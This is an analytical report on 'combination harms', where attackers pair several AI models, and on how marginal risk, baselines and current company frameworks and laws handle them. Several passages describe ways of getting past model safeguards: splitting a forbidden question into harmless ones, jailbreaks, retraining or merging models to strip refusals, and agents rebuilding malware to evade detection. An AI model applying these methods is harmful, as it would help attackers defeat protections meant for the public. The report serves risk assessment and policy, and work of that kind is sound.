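Attackers use several models, sometimes for ordinary practical reasons. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) summarises some early cases that OpenAI described in October 2025. A Russian influence operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for a separate video generator. Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research and refine automated phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords), which they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI found that attackers were mostly improving tactics they already used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds the case of a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model, and notes that attackers may switch models at different stages of their work.

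The video case needed two kinds of model because a text model can't make a video. But a person could have written the prompts, so ChatGPT may only have saved the operation time. The phishing case looks more like the combinations tested in experiments because one model helped prepare work for another, but the account doesn't show that DeepSeek would have been inadequate alone.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist's AI agents gathered information about targets, reviewed code and vetted findings from different AI models. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Having one model check another's findings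 can catch mistakes, but a model can also check its own work, so the attack might have succeeded with Claude alone.

Other attackers treat models as interchangeable. One Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's test system into revealing its access keys for several model providers, used them to continue attacking, and then targeted about thirty other AI companies in four days. *AI in the underground*, by the security vendor Sophos, found sellers offering access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and one advertising several models as a way to save money. These attackers and sellers may want several models because any of them will do, which is close to the opposite of a combination harm.

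Some of the most serious operations in Anthropic's account seem to have relied heavily on a single company's models. A Russian espionage group used AI at every stage of attacks on more than 20 organisations, including agents that rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it. A Chinese-speaking group ran continuous searches for unknown flaws in security products, with Claude as the central coordinator. Both groups also used conventional hacking tools. Anthropic found its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, in only one misuse case, which involved illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). A great deal of harm was therefore possible without the strongest models and, as far as the evidence shows, without a second model.

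The clearest real-world example is a language model combined with a hacking framework, a program that directs AI agents through the steps of an attack. Security testers originally developed many of these frameworks to find weaknesses before criminals do. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency attributes the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to frameworks used with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission.

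This pairing comes closer to a real combination harm than most of the cases involving several models. The framework needs a model to make its decisions, and the model attacks faster and more thoroughly when the framework directs it. But the NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability. The pairing made existing attacks cheaper and more persistent. No particular framework is essential, since the agency named five others besides Artex, and the Russian espionage group built its own system.

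Threat reports are a poor guide to how common such combinations are. A company sees only the use of its own models, and skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cautions. These alternatives are becoming more attractive. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that open-weight models are approaching the cyber capabilities of the leading commercial ones, and that underground markets sell models with their safeguards defeated. Even on monitored services, an attacker's use of several models is easy to miss. In one of the October 2025 cases, OpenAI read a report by Anthropic and recognised an attacker it had previously disrupted. The attacker's use of both companies' models became apparent only then.

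## How can the danger added by one release be measured when it depends on the others?

The usual way to measure the danger of a release is to compare the world with the model to the world without it. Let *S* be the set of models that are available, and let *R*(*S*) be the risk when attackers can use any of them, separately or together. Let *B* be the baseline set, meaning the models and tools that people are assumed to have already. The marginal risk of a new model *m* is then

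*R*(*B* with *m*) − *R*(*B*).

Marginal risk covers combination harms in principle, because *R*(*B* with *m*) includes everything an attacker could do by using *m* alongside the models in *B*. But developers mostly compare the new model's test scores with those of existing models, which leaves combinations out. A model's marginal risk also depends on which models are in *B*, so it has no single value.

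The examples below measure *R* as the success rate of an attack, because experiments can measure that directly. But a success rate leaves out how many people would attempt the attack and how much damage each success would do. Additional expected harm per year would be a better unit, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) translates companies' thresholds for cyber capabilities into it. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, and replacing them would require incident records, expert estimates and audited tests of safeguards.

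### Where the idea came from

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues proposed the concept of marginal risk in a policy brief in December 2023, when governments were considering how to regulate open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the brief as urging people to judge the risk of these models relative to closed models or existing technologies. For example, a model that recites facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

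Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a six-step procedure. An assessor describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Six of seven earlier studies of misuse had not completed all the steps.

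Kapoor and colleagues also applied the procedure to two threats. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, but this was before the far more capable models of 2026. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users can adapt an open model to depict a particular person and easily get around its safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't be used to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, account for dangers nobody has thought of, or make developers coordinate. The last two limits matter a great deal for combination harms, because an assessor may not think of the dangerous combination and no single developer controls all of it. But the procedure allows hypothetical baselines. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of comparing an open release with a more restricted one, and an assessor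 could also include a model expected next year in the baseline.

### Two models, two orders of release

In the coding experiment by Jones and colleagues, an attacker succeeded, in rounded figures, 0% of the time with Claude 3 Opus alone, 3% with Llama 2 70B alone and 43% with both.

| Order of release | Risk added by A | Risk added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 | 43 |
| B first, then A | 40 | 3 |
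| Average of the two orders | 20 | 23 |

The interaction is the joint risk minus the risk of each model alone, or 43 − 0 − 3 = 40 percentage points here.

One possible rule makes each developer responsible for whatever danger its model adds when it is released. Under this last-release rule, B's developer is responsible for all 43 points if B comes second, but only 3 if B comes first. A's developer is responsible for 40 points if A comes second and none if A comes first. The practical argument for the rule is that the later developer can see both models and may be the only one still able to prevent the harm. But the rule also encourages developers to rush, because one that expects its model to be dangerous alongside a rival's can avoid responsibility for the combined danger by releasing first.

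When models are substitutes, the last-release rule makes the opposite mistake and assigns too little danger to the last release. A reader's reply to *marginal risk is bs*, a forum essay attacking the concept, gives an extreme example. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and each such system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The first system to reach that level decides the outcome. With one developer, the chance of disaster is 72%. A second adds 14.4 percentage points, and a third, though exactly as reckless as the first, adds only 2.9, for a total of about 89%.

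The same problem appears when we add up the risk each developer could prevent by holding back. For A and B, the sum is 40 + 43 = 83 points, almost twice the actual risk. For the three reckless developers, it is less than 9 points, about a tenth of the actual risk. We therefore can't find the total risk by adding marginal risks.

### Dividing the risk between developers

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint result among the people who produced it. It averages what each model adds over all possible orders of release, so the shares don't depend on timing. A's share is (0 + 40) / 2 = 20 points and B's is (43 + 3) / 2 = 23, which add up to 43. With two models, each developer's share is its own model's separate risk plus half of the interaction.

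This could be a fair way to share the cost of something like better defences, but it doesn't determine who should withhold a model. Withholding A would prevent 40 points of risk, twice A's share, and withholding B would prevent all 43. If B's weights are already public, only A's developer can still reduce the risk by withholding a model, whatever the shares are. If A is much more useful to the public than B, withholding B would be better, but the Shapley value doesn't include benefits.

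The shares also change when someone releases a substitute. Suppose another company publishes a model identical to B, and the attack needs A and either of the two. The total risk is still 43 points, but A's share rises from 20 to about 27, even though A hasn't changed, and B and its copy get about 8 each. B's developer can no longer prevent anything by acting alone, because an attacker would use the copy.

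A developer that could not have prevented a harm alone may still bear some responsibility for it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), compares this to someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable. Each company's marginal contribution is zero, but the Shapley value would give each a fifth of the responsibility.

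### Choosing the baseline set

In the coding experiment, the danger added by a release depends heavily on which models are already available. Suppose *R*(*S*) is the success rate of the best single model or pair in the set *S*. If only Llama 2 70B is already available, Claude 3 Opus adds 40 points to *R*(*S*). If all five weak models are available, the attacker can already succeed 25% of the time with Mixtral. Combining Opus with Mistral 7B raises this to 50%, a gain of about 24 points, calculated from the unrounded rates. Jones and colleagues found that if the two smaller Claude models are available too, the attacker can already reach 42% by combining Haiku with Mistral 7B, so Opus adds only about 8 points.

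Each of the three answers is correct for its own baseline. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose the third, and a critic might prefer the first. Neither figure means much unless the baseline set is published with it.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about the baseline against which they measure added risk. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers also compare their models with human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models.

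The choice of baseline can also affect which dangers a company examines. The Frontier Model Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks where a new model is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. If the baseline is broad enough, almost any model looks like an alternative to some existing tool.

Comparison with competitors is the most controversial choice, partly because some companies' policies would let them relax their safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues examine when this would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it easily. The interaction between the models, as described above, would also have to be zero, meaning that attackers would gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider this last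 condition unlikely to hold.

Even gathering the facts for such a comparison is difficult. Companies struggle to measure their own models' capabilities and know less about a rival's. If a company overestimates what a rival's model can do, or fails to notice some of that model's safeguards, its own release will look safer than it is.

### How small additions become a large risk

Suppose a developer may release any model that adds less than 5 points of risk, and each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Twelve models that add 4 points each will all pass, yet together they add 48 points, almost ten times the limit. If risk were always measured against the original baseline, the second model would fail because it would bring the total to 8 points.

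Risk grows even faster if the limit for each release is a percentage of the current risk. If each release is allowed to add 10%, the risk after 24 releases is almost ten times its original level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make risk grow exponentially. It objects most strongly to comparing each open-weight release with the previous one, since nobody can withdraw the earlier models if the total risk turns out to be too high.

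*marginal risk is bs* points out two further weaknesses. A developer can get a large increase past the limit by dividing it into smaller steps, so a model that would add 8 points could be released as two versions that add 4 each. A limit on each company also does little to restrain the total if there are many companies. If ten of them each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends first deciding how much risk is tolerable and then keeping that level fixed. Other industries do this. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation standard that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers would find such a standard hard to apply because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating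 their absolute probability. Marginal risk is popular partly because it is easier to measure.

Once earlier releases have reached a fixed ceiling on total risk, any new model fails the test, even if it adds no risk and blocking it would make nobody safer. A sensible decision therefore needs both the total risk, to judge whether the situation has become intolerable, and the marginal risk, to judge whether withholding a particular model would help. Someone also needs to act when the total is too high but each new model adds little, and no developer has that job. Ziosi and colleagues list the accumulation of risk across many developers as an unsolved problem for risk management.

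The total doesn't have to keep rising, because *R*(*S*) depends on society's defences as well as on the available models. Repairing software flaws faster, for example, can lower it even if no model is withdrawn. The *International AI Safety Report* argues that stronger defences could also keep marginal risk low as models improve.

### OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss

OpenAI made one of the most detailed public comparisons of this kind before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two main questions: whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach the company's "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI answered no to both.

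Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain how OpenAI tested this. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars. They first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests. They then trained it on biology questions, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. The baseline included three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below the High threshold.

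On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 once, by one point, and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best open model, though often by a small margin. Its clearest lead was on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, where it did significantly better than the other open models. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity, it never beat o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

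Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small. They retrained only gpt-oss, so the rival open models could probably have done better than their scores suggest, which would make the real gap smaller and support that conclusion. The evidence is weaker for cybersecurity because the only baseline was o3, a closed model, so the comparison can't show how much gpt-oss added to what people could already do with open models.

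The study accounted for combinations indirectly. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker might get from jailbreaking a closed model or splitting a harmful question into harmless ones. This is a reasonable stand-in if the attacker's second model contributes only a lack of refusals, but it is less reliable if that model also contributes ability or knowledge that o3 lacks.

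It also doesn't show whether gpt-oss would be a better partner for a closed model than the older open models are. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to pair o3, with its refusals intact, first with those models and then with gpt-oss. In the 2024 coding experiment, changing the weak partner made a much larger difference than changing the strong one, so gpt-oss could have added more risk as a partner than its own scores suggest. Wallace and colleagues mention combining gpt-oss with other language models as one of several methods that might have improved its performance.

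A comparison made on the day of release will also go out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will trigger a new evaluation. They observe that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models against a baseline. Wallace and colleagues warn that their own method has a weakness, because a series of open releases could reach dangerous capabilities without any one of them being a clear step up. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

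### The number of combinations

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If fifty models are already available, the developer of the next one would have to test 50 new pairs and 1,225 new groups of three. With 300 tasks for each, as in the coding experiment, that makes 382,500 results to check, and Jones and colleagues found 12,000 too many for paid experts to review. The real number would be higher, because the models in a group can swap roles and users can modify open models. Calculating the Shapley value takes even more testing because it requires the risk of every possible subset, and fifty models have about a quadrillion subsets.

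Testing the new model only with a baseline set keeps the work manageable. If the developer chooses five existing models and tools as the most relevant, the new model adds only 5 pairs and 10 groups of three, or 4,500 results at the same rate. But the test will miss any danger that requires a component outside the set, including one the developer doesn't know about or one nobody has released yet.

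Testing a new release only in combination with the models that have the best individual scores can miss the pairings that add the most danger. In the coding experiment, Mixtral had the highest score of any weak model alone, but Claude 3 Opus added only 6 points to its score, compared with 40 points to Llama 2 70B's. The most useful model for an attacker to add is the one that supplies what the new model lacks, and individual tests aren't designed to identify it.

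### Guarantees that survive combination

Testing would be much easier if passing an individual test guaranteed something about combinations. Computer scientists have looked for such guarantees in other fields, with mixed results.

In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two computer systems that each meet a definition of security can fail to meet it when connected. In a simplified version of his example, each system handles secret messages and publicly announces whether it has handled an odd or even number of them. Each also sends a random number of dummy messages, so the announcement alone reveals nothing. If the systems are connected so that all the dummies pass between them, both count the same dummies. When one then announces "odd" and the other "even", an observer knows that a real secret message has arrived from outside.

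McCullough proposed a stricter definition that still holds when systems are connected, and John McLean later developed a general theory of which security properties hold under which kinds of connection. So engineers can solve the problem when they can describe exactly what a system does and how it connects to others. Nobody can describe a language model this precisely, and an attacker can connect two models in any way that ordinary text allows.

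Privacy research has produced a more useful guarantee, called differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006. Organisations used to publish personal data after removing the names, but others could often identify people by combining the remaining details with information from elsewhere. Differential privacy limits how much any published result can depend on one person's data. Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε measures the loss of privacy and *e* is about 2.718.

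These losses add up, so if a hospital publishes ten statistics with ε = 0.1 each, the total loss is at most 1. A single statistic can change the probabilities by a factor of at most about 1.1, and all ten together by at most about 2.7. These limits hold whatever else an attacker knows. To guarantee them, the hospital has to add random noise, which makes its statistics less accurate, and keep track of the total loss.

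AI capability has no comparable bound. Two models with separate success rates of 0% and 3% reached 43% together, and nothing in the separate results would have ruled out 100%. Differential privacy works because the publisher controls how strongly the result depends on each person, but a developer can't control how much a model contributes to an attack, because that depends on what the attacker's other tools lack. There is also no obvious equivalent of adding noise, since making a model worse at programming would hurt honest programmers as much as attackers.

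In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to define such a bound for a model's answers. They consider an attacker who wants the answer to a forbidden question and instead asks a guarded model a series of harmless ones. If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer is *p* beforehand and *p′* afterwards, the leakage is *p′* × ln(*p′*/*p*). A rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of about 2. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only about 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

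The danger added by one release is a form of marginal risk, with the attacker's own model as the baseline. One experiment used Mistral 7B to send questions about hazardous biology to a larger, filtered model. Average leakage was 0.95 when Mistral 7B split up the questions and 0.43 when it used a jailbreak.

Glukhov and colleagues then prove a result similar to the one for differential privacy. If a safeguard limits the expected leakage from each answer to ε, then *k* answers leak at most *k* × ε plus a term for the dependencies between answers. Under some assumptions that term is zero, so the limit is *k* × ε.

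For combination harms, though, the extra term can account for all of the danger. Suppose one answer gives a coded message and another gives the key. Neither reveals anything alone, so ε is zero, but together they reveal the message. The bound is still correct, but it is useful only if someone can calculate how the answers depend on each other. Checking every combination of questions directly has the same problem as checking every combination of models, because the number of combinations grows too fast.

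The safeguard that Glukhov and colleagues propose also makes a model less useful, because it sometimes returns a blank instead of an answer. A model that answers only a fifth of the affected questions keeps only a fifth of its usefulness on them. They prove that any safeguard meeting their definition must also limit what honest users can learn.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker's prior knowledge falls within a certain range, and a new model from another company could move it outside that range. It covers only one guarded model's answers, so it can't limit what an attacker learns by asking several models. And it doesn't protect models with open weights, because a user who runs the model privately can leave out the safeguard and ask as many questions as they like.

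## What do current release rules say about other models, and who answers for a combination?

None of the main company frameworks or laws clearly requires a developer to test a new model alongside other companies' models before release. Most cover the tools attached to a model, and some let a developer relax its own safeguards in response to a rival's release. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to covering combinations. US courts have not settled whether either developer is responsible if a combination causes harm, and the closest precedents are asbestos cases.

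### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July in version 3.4, starts from the idea that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do together. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

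In this policy, other companies' models matter mostly as an argument for going ahead. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower, given the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, both the board and a separate group of trustees must approve.

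These steps make it harder to use a rival's recklessness as an excuse. But the definition treats other models only as alternatives to Anthropic's and leaves out the possibility that they make Anthropic's models more dangerous.

No clause in the policy requires testing a model alongside another developer's models, though some of the wording is broad enough to cover such tests. It says that, for known types of chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that its products will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who uses Claude for the hard part of an attack and an open model for the rest has used Anthropic's product, so a careful assessor would count that attack, but a less careful one could leave it out because the policy goes on to discuss only jailbreaking and theft of the weights.

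The policy handles the timing of reviews better. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models, so it will reassess a model that was safe in January after a better weak model appears in July. Extra reports between those dates depend on Anthropic's new models, not other developers'.

Competitors' behaviour can also tighten the requirements. If all competitors with highly capable models (roughly, models that can automate AI research) can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections and to delay its own models until it does. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it must show that it has contained the risk itself. Neither commitment covers the more ordinary situation where only some competitors are careful.

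Anthropic can do more than the policy requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause prevents combinations that need the new models, but Anthropic's models already on sale can still be combined with models that other developers release.

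### OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it is rewriting its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, after concluding that the document no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The announcement followed the Hugging Face break-in and a finding that the company's Astra model may have reached the framework's "critical" threshold for cyber capability.

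The 2025 framework covers tools in some detail. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best available scaffolds, meaning software that helps a model plan, use tools and check its work. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it also retrains the model. One critical threshold in cybersecurity describes a "tool-augmented model", and one in biology describes a model connected to laboratory equipment.

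When OpenAI's advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds as OpenAI's own model. This is a sensible way to find substitutes for that model, but the weaker model in a combination will usually not have crossed any threshold, so the review will miss it.

Second, a clause on rival releases lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out.

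The condition about overall risk could protect against harmful combinations, because overall risk includes what an attacker could do with both models. But the framework doesn't explain how to measure that risk. OpenAI could compare the two sets of safeguards and find that its own are still stronger, without assessing what the models can do together.

The framework is also limited to harms that are "net new", meaning that people could not already cause them at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021. OpenAI's separate compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, likewise measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools of 2021. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel weapons. An old baseline prevents a new model from looking harmless just because earlier releases already offer similar help, but it doesn't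 require developers to test the new model together with those releases.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, treats tools much as OpenAI's framework does. The company aims to test models with scaffolding and other additions, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build. It presents many of its protective measures as industry-wide recommendations, because they protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones. Its misuse thresholds mostly concern the additional harm expected from a model's help. This could include harm caused in combination with another model, but the wording doesn't require anyone to look for such combinations.

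Meta's original *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, starts with whole attack scenarios and works back to what a model would have to contribute. This is a promising way to find combinations because a scenario can include any number of tools. But Meta reserved its highest risk level, at which it would stop development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta would place a model that gave significant help without enabling the whole scenario one level lower, and would not release it.

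The word "uniquely" is a problem when components have substitutes. If two companies sell equally strong programming models, neither model uniquely enables an attack that could use either one. The lower level might cover both models, but only if the tests measure how much each contributes when combined with another model.

### Safeguards that work on one model

Testing a model without its refusals can partly detect harmful combinations. Claude 3 Opus helped the weak models so much in the 2024 experiment that, without its refusals, it could probably have written the flawed code itself. If so, testing a version without refusals would have revealed that ability.

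The difficulty comes at the next stage, when the developer argues that its safeguards make the ability safe to release. One of OpenAI's example arguments is that malicious users can't get at the ability because the model refuses harmful tasks and withstands jailbreaks. Opus could have done both, and its answers would still have helped Llama 2 70B write the flawed code. The framework's other main arguments are that monitoring will catch malicious users and that only trustworthy people will get access. Monitoring works poorly when the requests are ordinary programming questions. Restricting access would work better, but it means not offering the model to the general public.

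### The European code and US guidance

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act still applies to it.

The code lists a model's access to tools, including other AI models, and its interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. Signatories must also test models with the kind of scaffolding and tools that realistic attackers would have. Together, these provisions give a regulator good grounds to ask why a developer ignored another model that could obviously be combined with its own, but they do not require a developer to test any particular combination.

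The code also requires a signatory to update its report on a model after release if it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. OpenAI therefore commits to documenting the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that could happen. A developer could list "an open model that can use this model's help to write working attacks" as one such condition, and nothing in the code prevents the EU's AI Office from asking a developer to do so.

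Another provision, by contrast, lets a signatory do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The comparison relies largely on the two models' separate capabilities. In the coding experiment, Llama 2 70B looked much safer than Mixtral when each worked alone, but it was the more effective partner for Opus. A regulator who relied on the solo scores would have allowed less work on the more dangerous partner.

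People who modify or merge models mostly fall outside these duties. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines use this threshold as an indication that the change is significant. Training an adapter usually takes far less, and averaging the weights of two models takes almost none, so computing power is a poor guide to whether a merged model has stopped refusing harmful requests.

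In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on misuse (AI 800-1). The second draft, from January 2025, emphasises marginal risk and the different roles of companies along the AI supply chain. NIST asks developers to consider what a malicious person could do with the model that existing tools don't already allow. An assessor can apply this test to combinations, but is as free to choose a convenient baseline as a company writing its own rules.

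### California's combination clause

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

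The definition excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". A developer whose model did contribute materially can't rely on this exclusion, even if the harm arose from a combination. The exclusion may add very little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

SB 53's forerunner, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, had a more precise clause. The clause excluded harm from a model combined with other software, "including other models", if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause the harm. SB 53 leaves out the reference to other models, although "software" presumably includes them.

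Losing the reference to ability matters more. An experimenter can measure how much one model adds to another's ability, as Jones and colleagues did, whereas contribution to "the harm" is harder to establish before anything has happened. But SB 1047's wording fits only one direction well. It concerns what the covered model adds to the other software, which suits a capable model helping a weak one. In the other direction, the weak model contributes willingness and doesn't make Opus better at programming.

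Other parts of SB 53's definition already exclude many combinations. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In a typical combination harm, a person picks the models and passes work between them, and a developer could argue that this is meaningful oversight. That argument gets weaker as agents run more of the attack themselves. The provision on help with biological and chemical weapons doesn't have this limit, but "expert-level assistance" might not cover a series of harmless answers that another model puts to use.

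The weak model will often escape the law altogether. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on two trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23,

which is less than a hundredth of California's threshold. It is also less than a tenth of the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Newer open models are larger, but a model doesn't have to be near either threshold to be a useful partner.

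SB 53 is stricter when the substitute is another model. A developer may disregard information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source such as a textbook. The source can't be a foundation model, the broad category that includes large language models, so a rival's chatbot doesn't count.

### New York's lost test

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring tests of combinations than any other US law discussed here. It required developers to describe how they would test whether someone could combine a model with other software in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

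It was more lenient about harm that a person inflicts using a model. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in causing it, the person's action was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm by reasonable means. The last requirement is the hardest to meet for combinations, because a developer can often foresee that someone will misuse programming help but may have no reasonable way to tell that person's questions from everyone else's.

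Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments replaced most of the original text with wording close to California's, and the amended law takes effect in January 2027. The original text is still a useful example of how a legislature can require tests of combinations in a few words.

Federal law could spread California's approach further. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for national regulation that would, in part, write recent and pending state laws into federal law, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the blueprint appeared alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. If Congress copied the state definitions unchanged, "materially contribute" would become the national test for combinations, but its meaning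 would still be unsettled.

| Rule | What tests cover | Effect of another company's release | Contribution required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No stated duty to include other companies' models | Can support going ahead, or raise the standard to match | Significant help to attackers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Scaffolds and tools | Can permit weaker safeguards | Meaningful help beyond older tools |
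| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Scaffolds and other additions | Protection depends on what others adopt | Additional expected harm |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whole attack scenarios | Can make a model less "unique" | Unique enablement at the top level |
| EU code, July 2025 | Tools, with other models as a source of risk | Can require an updated report | Risk specific to advanced capabilities |
| SB 53, in force 2026 | Left to the developer | None stated | Material contribution |
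| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Combination with other software | None stated | Substantial factor, if a person inflicts the harm |

### Contributing to harm and adding to risk

SB 53 doesn't specify who must compensate the victims of an attack. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own published framework, but victims can't sue under the Act. They would have to rely mainly on tort law, the general law on compensation for injuries, which varies between states.

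The statutes borrow some of their language from tort law. In California, a cause is a substantial factor if a reasonable person would consider that it contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" is similar, and a court might interpret it the same way, but no court has yet ruled on its meaning.

Under this reading, contribution differs from marginal risk. Suppose an attacker uses Claude for the programming but could have gotten the same result with GPT. Claude's marginal risk is zero, but a court could well find that Claude contributed substantially to the harm, because tort law generally doesn't excuse a person who causes an injury just because someone else was ready to cause it. So a company could correctly report that its release added no risk and still face a claim after an attack.

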